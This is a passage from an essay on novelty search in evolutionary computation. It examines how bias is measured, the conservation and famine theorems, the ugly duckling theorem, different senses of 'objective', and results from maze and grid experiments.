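The theorem therefore isn't evidence that a method without prior assumptions would do badly, because if such a method did well for any reason, its bias in this sense would be positive. Here, Montañez and colleagues mainly add a way to measure bias to Mitchell's account.

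They conclude that "unbiased algorithms are useless", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. They measure success as the chance that an average sample hits the target, because runs differ in length and genetic algorithms often sample the same point again. This can differ greatly from the chance of hitting the target at least once during a run.

Suppose three searches each draw eight samples from the eight three-bit strings, with 111 as the target. The first picks a string at random and samples it all eight times. The second draws uniformly at random, with repeats allowed. The third goes through all eight strings in a random order. Averaged over runs, every string gets exactly 1/8 of the samples in each search, so all three have zero bias towards any possible target. Yet they find 111 in 12.5 per cent, about 66 per cent and 100 per cent of runs, respectively. The differences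 come entirely from how far each search avoids repeating itself. The archive in novelty search also helps to avoid repetition, so part of its contribution may not register as bias.

### The conservation theorem

Montañez and colleagues also show that the biases of any search sum to zero over all targets of a given size, because every candidate belongs to the same number of those targets.

Four candidates form six pairs, and each candidate is in three of them. Adding up the search's chances of hitting each pair therefore counts every candidate's share three times, and because the shares sum to 1, the total is 3. Uniform sampling hits each pair with probability 1/2, so its total is also 3. The biases of the six pairs therefore sum to zero whatever the four shares are. For the search with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, each of the three pairs containing candidate a has a bias of +0.3, and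 each of the other three has a bias of −0.3.

In general, each of $n$ candidates belongs to $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ targets of size $k$, so the search's chances of hitting each target, summed over all targets of size $k$, equal $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$. Uniform sampling gives the same total, $\binom{n}{k} \cdot \frac{k}{n}$. The argument uses only the fact that the search's probabilities for the candidates add up to 1, so it covers every algorithm and every distribution of information resources.

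The theorem allows an algorithm to be favourably biased towards many distinct targets at once, although Montañez and colleagues describe it as showing that none can be. Suppose a search never samples one of 1,000 candidates, perhaps because the programmer knows it to be useless, and samples the other 999 uniformly. It then has a positive bias of about one in a million towards each of the 999 single-candidate targets it can hit, and together these biases balance its bias of −0.001 towards the remaining one.

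A search can also spread its losses thinly. If it samples one of 1,000 candidates with probability 0.5005 and divides the rest evenly, each of the other 999 has probability 0.0005, half what it would have under uniform sampling. On average, the search would need twice as many samples to find any particular one of those, but it would find the favoured one about 500 times as fast. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely each candidate is to be the one wanted, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

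### The famine theorem

The size of the biases matters in what Montañez and colleagues call the famine of applicable targets. Write $p$ for $k/|\Omega|$, the chance of hitting a target of size $k$ under uniform sampling. Then the share of all such targets towards which a search has a bias of at least $q$ is no more than

$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

This follows from conservation and the fact that probabilities can't be negative. By conservation, the search's chance of hitting a target, averaged over all targets of that size, is exactly $p$. If more than a share $p/(p+q)$ of the targets had a chance of $p+q$ or higher, they alone would push the average above $p$. For the pairs of four candidates, $p$ is 0.5. With $q$ at 0.3, the bound is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent, so at most three of the six pairs can have a bias of 0.3 or more. The search in the example reaches this limit.

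The limit is severe for strong biases in large spaces. With 1,000 candidates and single-candidate targets, a search can have a bias of 0.5 or more towards only one target. The limit is mild for weaker biases. For example, a search that divides its sampling evenly among 500 of the 1,000 candidates would find any of those 500 targets twice as fast as uniform sampling does, but would never find the others.

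The theorem thus limits how many targets a search can strongly favour, but it counts every target equally. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 candidates out of 1,000, and nearly all of them are arbitrary collections that nobody would look for. Doing badly on those does no practical harm.

Montañez and colleagues claim that arguments like McDermott's against the practical importance of the no-free-lunch theorems are weaker against their own theorems, which count successful problems instead of averaging over a set closed under permutation. This is true of their results about a single fixed target, but not of the conservation theorem or the famine of applicable targets, which cover all targets of a given size. Permuting the candidates turns any target of size $k$ into another target of size $k$, so the set of these targets is closed under permutation, and the reply that real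 targets are a small and unusual selection works here too.

One result to which this reply does not apply is about training data. For a fixed target, the proportion of information resources on which a search succeeds with probability at least $q$ per sample is at most $(p + \mathrm{Bias})/q$. In Montañez and colleagues' example, a learner has to find one of $2^{10}$ acceptable ways of labelling 100 cases, out of $2^{100}$. If its bias towards them is zero, the chance of receiving a training set that gives it a success rate of at least one half is at most $2^{-89}$. Raising the bias to 0.25 raises the bound to about one half. The bias is an average over the same training sets, so the result amounts to the fact that few of them can give a high success rate when the average is low.

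### Is uniform sampling neutral?

Any search that doesn't give all candidates the same probability has a positive bias towards some of them. Uniform random sampling has zero bias towards every target, but only relative to a particular list of candidates, and someone has to draw up that list.

Suppose the eight strings are genomes, the codes from which an evolutionary algorithm builds its candidates, and a genome's behaviour is the number of ones it contains. The eight genomes then have only four different behaviours.

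| Behaviour (number of ones) | Genomes | Chance, uniform over genomes | Chance, uniform over behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

A search that samples genomes uniformly has zero bias on the list of genomes, but on the list of behaviours it has a bias of +1/8 towards having one 1 and −1/8 towards having no 1s. A search that samples behaviours uniformly, then picks at random among the genomes that produce the chosen behaviour, has zero bias on the list of behaviours. It has a bias on the list of genomes of +1/8 towards 000, which it picks a quarter of the time, and −1/24 towards 001, which it picks one time in twelve.

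The conservation theorem holds on both lists, because its proof assumes a fixed list. The *reference measure* is the distribution that someone treats as neutral when measuring a bias. In this example, uniform sampling over genomes and uniform sampling over behaviours are two reference measures, and a search that matches one is biased relative to the other. With three or more candidates, no way of sampling is even on every list, because if the candidates have equal shares, grouping two of them as one behaviour makes the shares unequal.

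The gap grows quickly with the length of the genome. With 30 binary digits, sampling genomes uniformly produces the string of all ones about once in a billion draws, and about 96 per cent of draws have between 10 and 20 ones. Sampling the 31 behaviours uniformly produces all ones once in 31 draws on average. Novelty search rewards spread over behaviours, so a defender who calls a run even-handed and a critic who calls it heavily biased may be comparing it with different baselines, uniform sampling of behaviours and uniform sampling of genomes.

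The programmer chose the encoding, so storing genomes in the computer does not make them the true list. If a second code produced the same candidate as 000, uniform sampling over the nine codes would raise that candidate's chance from 1/8 to 2/9, although its behaviour had not changed.

The possible networks in the maze experiments cannot be sampled uniformly, because there are infinitely many of them and no distribution gives every item on an endless list the same positive chance. A programmer could cap the size of the networks, but uniform sampling would then favour networks near the cap, because large structures outnumber small ones. Among all binary strings of one to ten digits, for example, just over half have exactly ten. NEAT, the algorithm used in the experiments, favours small networks instead. Neither approach is obviously the neutral starting point.

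### The ugly duckling

Comparing candidates on every feature they could possibly have does not avoid the need to choose a list of behaviours. If all features count equally, any two distinct things are equally similar, so an ugly duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans. Satosi Watanabe named this result the *ugly duckling theorem*, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

Here a feature is any set of things, and a thing has the feature if it belongs to the set. Any two of $n$ things share exactly $2^{n-2}$ features (Imafuku, 2025, *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*), because a set containing both can include or leave out each of the other $n-2$ things. Among the eight genomes, 000 and 001 therefore share $2^6 = 64$ features, and so do 000 and 111. Some of the features that 000 and 001 share sound sensible, such as having fewer than two ones, and others don't, such as being 000, 001 or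 110.

The number of differences is constant too, since each member of any pair has 64 features that the other lacks. Blumson points out in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) that if resemblance is the proportion of features that two things have in common, every pair scores 64/192, or one third.

Suppose novelty search measures the distance between two genomes by the number of features on which they differ. Every pair of distinct genomes is then 128 apart, so every genome that the search hasn't already recorded gets the same novelty score. The search could still avoid repeats, but it would have no basis for preferring one new genome to another. Using fewer features restores differences in distance, and those differences depend on which features are chosen.

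| Pair of genomes | All 256 features | Digits that differ | Difference in number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 and 001 | 128 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 and 100 | 128 | 2 | 0 |
| 001 and 110 | 128 | 3 | 1 |

The string 001 is closer to 000 than to 100 when compared digit by digit, but 001 and 100 are the same behaviour when only the number of ones counts. Lehman and Stanley made a choice of this kind in the maze when they recorded only the stopping point.

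Philosophers disagree about whether some features should count more than others. One response to Watanabe is that only some sets correspond to real properties. Blumson argues that many versions of this idea fail. If a theory drops only the properties that nothing has, any two distinct things still resemble each other to degree one third. If it keeps only the most specific properties, of which each thing has exactly one, any two distinct things resemble each other to degree zero. He argues that even David Armstrong's well-known intermediate theory makes the degree the same for every pair. Blumson would instead keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

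Titelbaum, in *Not Enough There There*, is less hopeful about a parallel problem, how evidence can favour one conclusion over another. He argues that which conclusion the evidence favours depends on the language used to state it, and that separating natural from non-natural properties does not remove the difficulty. He starts from Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the next one. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of the same dependence on language and proves a general theorem that covers both.

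Imafuku weights features without relying on anyone's sense of what is natural. Each feature's weight falls with the length of the computer programs that generate its set, so features with short descriptions count most. A setting that works like temperature in physics controls how steeply the weights fall. At low temperatures the shortest programs dominate and some pairs are more alike than others. As the temperature rises without limit, all pairs become equally alike, as in the ugly duckling result.

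Weighting by program length replaces a choice of features with another preference, for short programs. Wolpert similarly objects that work using program length to argue against the no-free-lunch theorems simply assumes a particular distribution over problems. Weighting by length may be a sensible assumption, but the ugly duckling theorem can't justify it, because the theorem treats all unequal weightings alike.

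An experimenter can set up a novelty search without settling the philosophical dispute. The experimenter needs only weights that suit the task, and may have good evidence for them. The theorem shows only that equal weights are inadequate, so the experimenter must choose others or let a program choose them.

### Who names the target?

All these theorems measure a search's success against a target that an observer has named. The search may have no access to the target, and the calculation works for any set of candidates the observer picks, even one picked after the search has finished.

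Suppose a programmer means to sample the eight strings uniformly, but a fault in the random number generator makes the program draw 111 half the time and each of the other strings one time in 14. Its bias towards {111} is 3/8, which one might expect from a search built to find that string. The program also has a positive bias towards every other set that contains 111, such as {000, 111}, except the set of all eight strings. That makes 127 sets in total, including {111}. Nobody would say that the fault aims at 111, let alone at all 127 sets, and nothing in the mathematics identifies one of them as the program's target.

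The formula for bias gives the same number whether a designer chose an algorithm's preferences with a task in mind or the preferences arose by accident. Montañez and colleagues sometimes describe bias as a predisposition towards a target and as a record of what the algorithm assumes about its task, but those descriptions suit the first case. A critic who wants to call a bias a hidden objective therefore needs evidence about how the search works or how it came to have that bias.

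If novelty search spreads its robots across the whole maze, it will have a positive bias towards networks that reach the goal, because uniform sampling would seldom produce such a network. It will also have a positive bias towards networks that stop in any other hard-to-reach corner. The goal differs from those corners only in that Lehman and Stanley wanted a robot to reach it.

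## Is a built-in bias the same thing as a hidden objective?

Novelty search may well have a bias towards networks that reach the maze's goal, although it doesn't use the goal to score them. Whether that bias is a hidden objective depends on what "objective" means. Defenders and critics of novelty search use the word in different senses, and the method has an objective in only some of them.

### Three senses of "objective"

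In the *target sense*, an objective is a target that steers the search. For example, if someone wants a robot to reach the far corner of a maze and breeds from whichever robots get nearest to it, reaching that corner is the search's objective.

In the *score sense*, an objective is a fixed rule that gives each candidate a number, as an objective function does. The rule doesn't need a target score. For example, a search that always prefers the faster of two robots has an objective in this sense even if no particular speed would count as success.

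In the *tendency sense*, an objective is anything that makes a search favour some outcomes over others, so "objective" means the same thing as "bias". The faulty random number generator that draws 111 half the time has an objective only in this sense, because no part of the program scores the strings or refers to 111.

Lehman and Stanley mostly use "objective" in the target sense. For them, an objective function rewards moving closer to a goal, and novelty search has no "final objective". In one sentence of their 2011 article, they write that the search attempts to maximise the novelty metric and has "no explicit objective". That sentence would contradict itself if every quantity a search maximises were an objective, but it is consistent if an objective has to be a goal to reach.

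Specialists still distinguish goals from objectives in this way. According to *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026), the goal of pure novelty search is to maximise the novelty score rather than the value of the objective function. In this usage, the algorithm has a goal but no objective.

Critics tend to use the other two senses. When Raisbeck and colleagues object that the results of a novelty search depend on its designer's beliefs, they are describing a tendency. Critics who point out that the search maximises something are using the score sense, or something close to it.

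### Does novelty search have a target?

Suppose an experimenter runs the maze experiment twice with the same random numbers, but counts a different corner as success in the second run. The maze and the robot's sensors stay the same. In an objective-based search, the new scores would change which robots breed, and the two runs would soon diverge. In novelty search, both runs would produce the same robots until one run stopped, because the definition of success only determines when to stop.

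A search might still have a target that nobody gave it, if "target" loosely means a place where the search always comes to rest. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts objective-based search, which converges on a solution, with novelty search, which moves away from states it has already visited. However, robots using novelty search in an enclosed maze will eventually run out of new places, and they could all come to rest somewhere.

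Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, tested what happens then. Their tasks included a maze and a simulated arm that pushes a ball around a square arena. They ran each method 20 times on each of these two tasks for 1,000 generations, recording each candidate's age and how far its behaviour was from its parent's.

After the objective-based search found the goal, its best candidates stayed in the population and grew older, while their offspring landed close to their parents. In novelty search, the population stayed young, and offspring kept landing far from their parents even after the search had explored the whole space.

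Doncieux and colleagues also tried a method that rewards robots for getting outside the region already explored, meaning the area inside a rubber band stretched around the earlier end points. This method drove the population to the borders of the space and kept it there. Nobody had set the borders as a target, but someone watching the runs might have guessed that they were one. Novelty search did not give that impression in these experiments.

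### Why novelty is not a fixed score over candidates

In the earlier single-corridor maze, one number gives a robot's final position. Two candidates stop at 0 and 10, and the search measures novelty by the distance to the nearest neighbour ($k = 1$). Which candidate scores higher depends on what is in the archive.

| Archive | Novelty of the robot at 0 | Novelty of the robot at 10 | Preferred robot |
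|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | The one at 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | The one at 0 |

No fixed score $s$ can reproduce these choices, because it would need $s(10) > s(0)$ to match the top row and $s(0) > s(10)$ to match the bottom row. The argument also works for larger $k$. With $k = 15$, for example, one can put fifteen earlier robots near 1 in one case and near 9 in the other.

The reversal can happen within a single run. Suppose the archive contains only 1, and the candidates are at 0 and 9.5. Their novelty scores are 1 and 8.5, so the search ranks the robot at 9.5 higher. If a robot then stops at 10 and enters the archive, the scores become 1 and 0.5, and the search ranks the robot at 0 higher. Neither candidate has changed, and neither exactly repeats an earlier behaviour.

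*Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) defines novelty as a function of a candidate and a reference set, which consists of the archive and the current population. If the reference set never changed, novelty would be an ordinary objective function, highest at the points farthest from everything in the set.

Doncieux and colleagues ran this experiment on the maze and the robot arm. They let novelty search run normally for a while, saved its reference set, and restarted from a random population. In one condition, they scored candidates against the saved set without updating it. In the other, the reference set kept changing as usual.

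To see what each population could produce, they generated 5,000 mutated offspring from every candidate. They divided the behaviour space into 2,500 cells and measured what share of the cells the offspring reached and how evenly the offspring were spread over those cells. Both measures dropped sharply after the restart, then soon recovered in the normal search but stayed low when the reference set was frozen. Much of what novelty search does therefore depends on the changing reference set, and the search explores noticeably worse with a fixed score in its place.

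These results also complicate Lehman and Stanley's statement that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty". The search breeds from the highest-scoring candidates in each generation, but over a whole run, finding novel candidates lowers the scores available. In a corridor that runs from 0 to 10, with only 0 in the archive, the highest possible score is 10. Once 10 is in the archive, the highest possible score is 5, for a robot in the middle. After that robot enters the archive, the highest possible score falls to 2.5. In an objective-based search that keeps its best candidate, the best score never falls in this way.

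### A fixed score over archives

A fixed rule can account for both choices in the table if it scores whole archives instead of single candidates. One such rule finds the spot in the corridor farthest from any archived robot and gives the archive a better score the shorter that distance is. If the archive contains 1, adding 0 leaves the far end of the corridor 9 units from the nearest archived robot, while adding 10 leaves no spot more than 4.5 units away, so the rule selects 10. If the archive contains 9, the distances are reversed and the rule selects 0.

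This rule, which measures how well the archive covers the space, doesn't always pick the same candidate as novelty search. Suppose the archive contains robots at 0, 4 and 10, and the candidates are at 2 and 5.5. Their novelty scores are 2 and 1.5, so novelty search picks 2. The coverage rule picks 5.5, because adding it leaves every point within 2.25 units of an archived robot, while adding 2 leaves the point at 7 with no archived robot closer than 3 units.

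For the corridor with $k = 1$, novelty search always prefers the candidate that gives the higher-ranked archive under another rule. This rule lists the gaps between neighbouring archived robots from shortest to longest, then compares two archives of the same size at the first place where their lists differ. The archive with the longer gap there ranks higher. In the last example, adding 2 gives gaps of 2, 2 and 6, while adding 5.5 gives 1.5, 4 and 4.5, so the archive with 2 ranks higher.

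To see why, suppose a candidate is $r$ units from its nearest neighbour. Adding it creates a gap of length $r$ and doesn't change any shorter gap, because any gap it splits must have been at least $2r$ long. Adding a less novel candidate, at distance $r' < r$, creates a gap of length $r'$ that is missing from the first candidate's list. The two lists first differ at that point, where the more novel candidate's list has the longer gap.

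The match applies to each choice separately, among the candidates that random changes produce, so the search may not end with the best possible archive. The argument also doesn't cover real novelty searches, which use larger values of $k$ and include the current population in the reference set.

Several researchers have described novelty search as pursuing an objective of this kind. According to *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021), it maximises the diversity of a set of solutions. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that the method really searches among archives for one in which no two points are close together and no point in the space is far from an archived one.

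Wiegand tested the claim that novelty search has no objective and keeps diverging. He ran a simplified version in an unbounded five-dimensional space, using seven combinations of population size and number of offspring, with 50 runs of 500 generations for each. In all seven, his measure of packing overtook his measure of coverage while coverage stopped improving, which he takes as a sign that the search had converged.

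The experiment is weaker evidence than his argument. By his definition, how well an archive is packed depends on the smallest distance between any two of its points, which can't increase as the archive gains points. But he reports half the largest distance, which can't decrease. A rise in this measure shows that the archive has become wider, but not how evenly spaced its points are. The claim that novelty search works on archives follows from how the method calculates its scores, so it doesn't depend on this measure.

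An objective that scores whole archives may give no reason to prefer one candidate over another. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, illustrate this with strings of 16 binary digits. They grew an archive by mutating strings already in it and keeping each new string only if it was far enough from all the others. The final archive held 478 of the 65,536 possible strings, and any two strings in it differ in at least four digits.

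Flipping the first digit of all 478 strings gives another archive that is spaced just as well. Flipping the right digits in every string can give an equally good archive that contains any chosen string. The objective therefore ranks archives without favouring any string. A corridor is less symmetrical, because robots at its two ends can be farther from the others, so a search with few robots in its archive will favour the ends.

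### Does novelty search sample behaviours evenly?

If novelty search favours well-spread archives, it might visit every part of the behaviour space about equally often in the long run. Stéphane Doncieux, Alban Laflaquière and Alexandre Coninx proposed such a model in *Novelty search* (2019), arguing that novelty search eventually behaves like uniform random sampling of that space.

New robots that stop in a crowded part of the maze have close neighbours, so they score low and seldom breed. The search shifts to emptier parts until those fill up too, and the selection pressure towards emptier parts disappears only when no part is more crowded than the rest.

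A programmer usually cannot sample the behaviour space directly. Picking stopping points in the maze at random would require knowing a network that takes the robot to each one, and finding those networks is the difficult part. The programmer can sample networks, but the relation between networks and stopping points is complicated. Under the 2019 model, novelty search gradually comes to sample behaviours evenly, even though it has direct access only to the networks.

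Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx checked that the model was consistent with a classic novelty search experiment. This is limited support for a general claim, but the 2020 experiments add some. In them, the offspring of novelty search populations were spread more evenly over the cells they reached than the offspring of populations selected for closeness to a goal, for distance from the explored region, or at random. Doncieux and colleagues expect novelty search to do worse when most mutated candidates fail outright, as when robots in a maze with narrow corridors crash into the walls near the start.

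Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) show in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* that evenness also depends on the archive. Their search starts from a single point in a behaviour space shaped like a long corridor coiled into a flat spiral. They first ran novelty search without an archive, scoring candidates only against the current population.

The experiment compared two ways of measuring distance, along the corridor or in a straight line through the walls. It also compared two encodings. In the first, random changes move a candidate equally far in both directions along the corridor, and in the second, they tend to push it outwards. Over 20 runs of each of the four combinations, the search covered the whole spiral only when it measured distance along the corridor and used the first encoding. With the other three combinations, it drifted towards the outer end. Straight-line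 distance makes the inner coils look crowded, because a robot there has neighbours just across the wall.

Adding an archive of unlimited size corrected the drift, even with both sources of bias present. The population moved outwards, turned back towards the centre once the outer coils had filled up, and kept swinging back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 entries were too small to bring it all the way back, and reliable coverage in a single run required more than 1,000 entries.

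In Salehi and colleagues' experiment, a large archive helps by sending the search back to areas it has already explored. A common explanation of the archive, which Lehman and Stanley also give, is that it prevents such returns.

If the 2019 model holds, novelty search has no long-run bias towards any behaviour, compared with uniform sampling of the behaviour space. Its remaining bias comes from the designer's choice of behaviours and distances. But the model describes the long run, and an experimenter who stops as soon as a robot reaches the goal may stop too early for it to apply. In that early period, the search can strongly favour some behaviours without anyone intending it, as it did on the spiral.

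### What the critics get right

A critic who uses "objective" in the score sense could object that novelty search only replaces one objective with another. The objection is nearly right. Lehman and Stanley's program computes a number for each candidate, and selection depends on that number just as it would on a fitness function. The number changes as the archive grows, but someone wrote the rule for calculating it, and that rule stays the same.

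*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) presents Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments as a demonstration of "objective-free search". That fits if "objective" means a target, but a critic who uses the word to mean a score would dispute the description.

Zare's own proposal has the same ambiguity. It is an untested framework in which small programs compete for a limited supply of computing energy, without a reward function or a human evaluator. Zare concedes that the equation that determines which programs survive is "a designed selection criterion", but argues that it measures viability within the simulated world rather than compliance with a human goal. Lehman and Stanley defend novelty search, which has a score but no target, in much the same way.

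Bowman and Grindrod, who are sympathetic to novelty search, attribute to it the "meta-objectives" of reaching out across the space and avoiding large holes. These goals conflict, since a search with a limited number of samples can extend its reach only by leaving wider gaps. Bowman and Grindrod also ask who decided which space to search, and why.

The critics are therefore right that the designer still influences a search that has no target. They are also right that an imperfect novelty measure has some of the dangers of an imperfect objective function. In both cases the search will exploit flaws in the number it maximises, as with the robot that scores by spinning on the spot.

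### When does it mean something to say that a search has an objective?

One can describe any process as maximising something. For any search, one can define a score that gives 1 to whatever the search does next and 0 to everything else, and the search maximises that score. The same method works for a program that lists strings in alphabetical order and for a stone rolling downhill. If the process makes random choices, one can define the score after seeing the outcome.

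The charge of a hidden objective faces a *triviality problem*. If a critic needs only to find some score that novelty search maximises, the critic will always succeed, and would also succeed with uniform random sampling. The charge would then not identify anything particular to novelty search.

The problem doesn't affect every claim about objectives. A fixed score over single candidates has to rank them the same way whatever happened earlier, and the corridor example shows that no such score fits some searches. The problem arises when the score can depend on the search's history, because it can then encode every choice the search made. A score over archives depends on history, so a critic who proposes one has to show that it does more than record those choices.

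Three requirements separate useful descriptions of a search's objective from trivial ones. The score should be fixed in advance, because a score revised after each step can fit any behavior. It should be short to state, since a table of everything the search did lists its choices without explaining them. And it should predict what the search will do when the setting changes.

| Description | Fixed and short? | Prediction in a changed setting |
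|---|---|---|
| Objective-based maze search reduces the distance to the goal | Yes | If the scores refer to a new goal, selection favours robots near it. This is true by construction. |
| Novelty search secretly aims at the goal | Yes | Once robots reach the goal, they settle there. Doncieux and colleagues found that the population kept moving. |
| Novelty search spreads its archive over the behaviour space | Yes | The population leaves regions that fill up and returns when others are fuller. Salehi and colleagues saw this with a large archive, but not with a small one. |
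| A search maximises whatever it happens to do | No | None |

The description in the third row is informative partly because it can be wrong. A prediction that novelty search always spreads its archive evenly would have failed for the spiral with an archive of 200 entries. This shows that the method achieves such coverage only under certain conditions, and that we can't predict it from the scoring rule alone.

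The same requirements help in judging whether a designer has built in a hidden target. Here the description applies to the designer's choices, so one can ask whether the designer would have chosen a different behaviour space for a different target. For the maze, the answer is probably yes. Lehman and Stanley recorded where the robots stopped because the task was to reach a location. If the task had been to visit as many rooms as possible, the same reasoning would have led them to record the rooms visited.

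Knowledge of the target therefore shaped the bias, but it doesn't give the search a target. Once the designer has chosen to record stopping points, the search treats the goal like any other spot in the maze.

### In which senses is search without an objective coherent?

If any tendency counts as an objective, only a search that favours nothing could lack one, and that search would do no better than chance. Every useful search therefore has an objective in this sense. Critics who use the word this way are right that novelty search has an objective, but the same is true of objective-based search, and their claim means only that novelty search has a bias.

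If "objective" means a target, the claim that novelty search has no objective is coherent and true. Novelty search chooses parents without regard to what the experimenter counts as success, and in Doncieux and colleagues' experiments it did not settle at a resting place. The search can still have a strong bias towards the experimenter's target, even one the designer put there on purpose, so the claim doesn't explain why the search succeeds.

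In the score sense, whether novelty search has an objective depends on whether the score applies to single candidates or to whole archives. No fixed score over single candidates reproduces its choices, so Lehman and Stanley's claim that it has no objective function is true for individual candidates. But novelty search favours some archives over others, and in the simplest case a short, fixed rule over archives matches its choices exactly. It therefore has something very like an objective for the archive as a whole. That objective depends on which differences between behaviours count, so a designer who changes the behaviour space changes the objective too.

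## How much does the choice of bias change what a novelty search finds?

If a different behaviour space gives novelty search a different objective for its archive, it should also change what the search finds. Researchers have tested this by changing one built-in choice and keeping the rest of the search the same. The behaviour space is only one of these choices. Gašperov and Đurasević (2023) point out in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* that the way candidates map to behaviours also depends on the structure of the robot's controller and on the environment.

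### The maze experiments of 2011

Lehman and Stanley's 2011 article is old work on small networks, but it is still useful because the variants share one robot and one set of algorithm settings. In the easier of its two mazes, novelty search and objective-based search both reached the goal in all 40 runs. Novelty search took an average of 18,274 evaluations (one evaluation is one robot's drive), and objective-based search took 56,334. In the harder maze, the score for closeness to the goal is more deceptive.

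| Variant of the hard maze | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Novelty search, recording the stopping point | 39 of 40 |
| Objective-based search, scoring closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Random scores | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty search, archive limited to 250 entries | 40 of 40 |
| Novelty search, recording only closeness to the goal | 11 of 40 |
| Novelty search, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 |
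| Objective-based search, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 |

Scoring robots by closeness to the goal worked no better than scoring them at random. (A later passage in the article gives 4 successes for objective-based search instead of 3, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The first two rows contain the famous result. The rows below help show how much of it came from rewarding novelty itself and how much from the setting in which the search ran.

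### What the walls did

When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from a maze, the robot could drive out into empty space. The success rate of novelty search fell from nearly 98 per cent to 5 per cent, although the behaviour description and the algorithm stayed the same. A robot that leaves the maze at a slightly different angle stops somewhere new, so the search can keep collecting new stopping points without producing a robot that can get round a wall. In the enclosed maze, the only unvisited places were further inside, and reaching them took the same skill as reaching the goal.

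Much of the bias towards the goal therefore came from the walls. Objective-based search did no better, with 2 successes in 100 against novelty search's 5, a difference that was not significant. Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in tasks such as classifying patterns, where neither walls nor physics limit what a candidate can do. As a remedy, they later tried giving zero novelty to any candidate that fails a minimum standard of performance. This shrinks the behaviour space much as the outer walls did, and the designer again needs some knowledge of the task to set the standard.

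### Which differences count

A search can maximise a robot's closeness to the goal or treat closeness as the behaviour to vary. In the second case, all robots that stop at the same distance from the goal count as alike. If the search first finds a robot in a dead end 40 units from the goal, a robot that later stops 40 units away on the real route no longer counts as new.

This version of novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. The search that used the same number as an objective succeeded 4 times, a difference that only just passes a one-tailed statistical test. The novelty search that recorded stopping points succeeded 39 times. Neither version of novelty search had more information about the goal than objective-based search did, so the gap between 11 and 39 comes from which robots each description treats as the same.

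Other changes to the description made little difference. Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from 2 by 2 squares up to about 17 million by 17 million, with 40 runs each. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search. The 4 by 4 grid, which distinguishes just 16 behaviours, needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as the original description. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations.

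They also tried a more detailed description of behaviour, recording the robot's position up to 200 times during its drive to give a list of up to 400 numbers. The search found the goal about as quickly as before. They suggest this is because NEAT tries small networks first, and these can't easily produce the countless erratic paths that would count as new under such a detailed description.

Lehman and Stanley conclude that treating different robots as the same does harm when it hides stepping stones, and that it is probably better to ignore only differences unrelated to the objective. A designer must know the objective to follow this advice, which partly clarifies their remark that the novelty measure must be fitted to the domain.

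### Candidates with the same prospects

Stepping stones are easy to recognise after a search has succeeded, so they are a poor basis for predictions. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) instead use a candidate's prospects, meaning how likely its descendants are to reach each level of success after a given number of mutations. They argue that a description of behaviour should treat candidates with similar prospects as the same and distinguish those whose prospects differ widely.

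To test this, they built a world simple enough that they could calculate a search's prospects. A candidate consists of four points on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. All four start in the corner (0, 0), and each mutation can move a point by up to three cells along each axis. The search succeeds when the first point reaches the opposite corner, (99, 99), and the other three points do not affect success. They used a plain genetic algorithm instead of NEAT and ran each set-up 70 times, each for up to two million evaluations.

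When the behaviour description covered only the first point, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average. When it also covered two of the irrelevant points, 21 of the 70 runs failed, and when it covered all four points, 29 failed.

Kistemaker and Whiteson then reduced the number of behaviours from 10,000 to 5,050 in two different ways. Folding the grid along the diagonal from start to goal merges cells such as (10, 60) and (60, 10), which are equally far from the goal and have the same prospects. With this fold, the average number of evaluations fell to 27,427. Folding the grid along the other diagonal also leaves 5,050 behaviours, but it merges cells with very different prospects, including the goal and the starting corner. Only 6 of the 70 runs with this fold succeeded.

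The better fold depends on where the goal is. If the goal were at (0, 99), the second fold would merge cells with equal prospects, but the first would merge the goal with the opposite corner, (99, 0). A description can therefore work very well for one target and very badly for another, even if its size and the algorithm stay the same.

A further test helps explain why only the coarsest grids slowed the maze search. Kistemaker and Whiteson merged neighbouring cells into square blocks. This never sped up the search, and it slowed the search once the blocks became wider than a mutation could reach. With mutations of up to 3 cells, the slowdown began between block widths of 2 and 5, and with mutations of up to 12 cells, it began between 10 and 20. Every candidate inside a block looks the same, so the search wanders at random until a mutation carries it out of the block.

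They also returned to the two original mazes and added a star-shaped one with many narrow corridors. In each, they compared recording only the robot's stopping point with recording its position at eight moments. The two descriptions did about equally well in the hard maze, and the stopping point alone did better in the medium maze. Contrary to their prediction, the stopping point alone did much worse in the star maze. They suspect that many robots got stuck in the corridors and ended up in nearly the same place by different routes, so that the route was a better guide to a robot's prospects than its stopping point.

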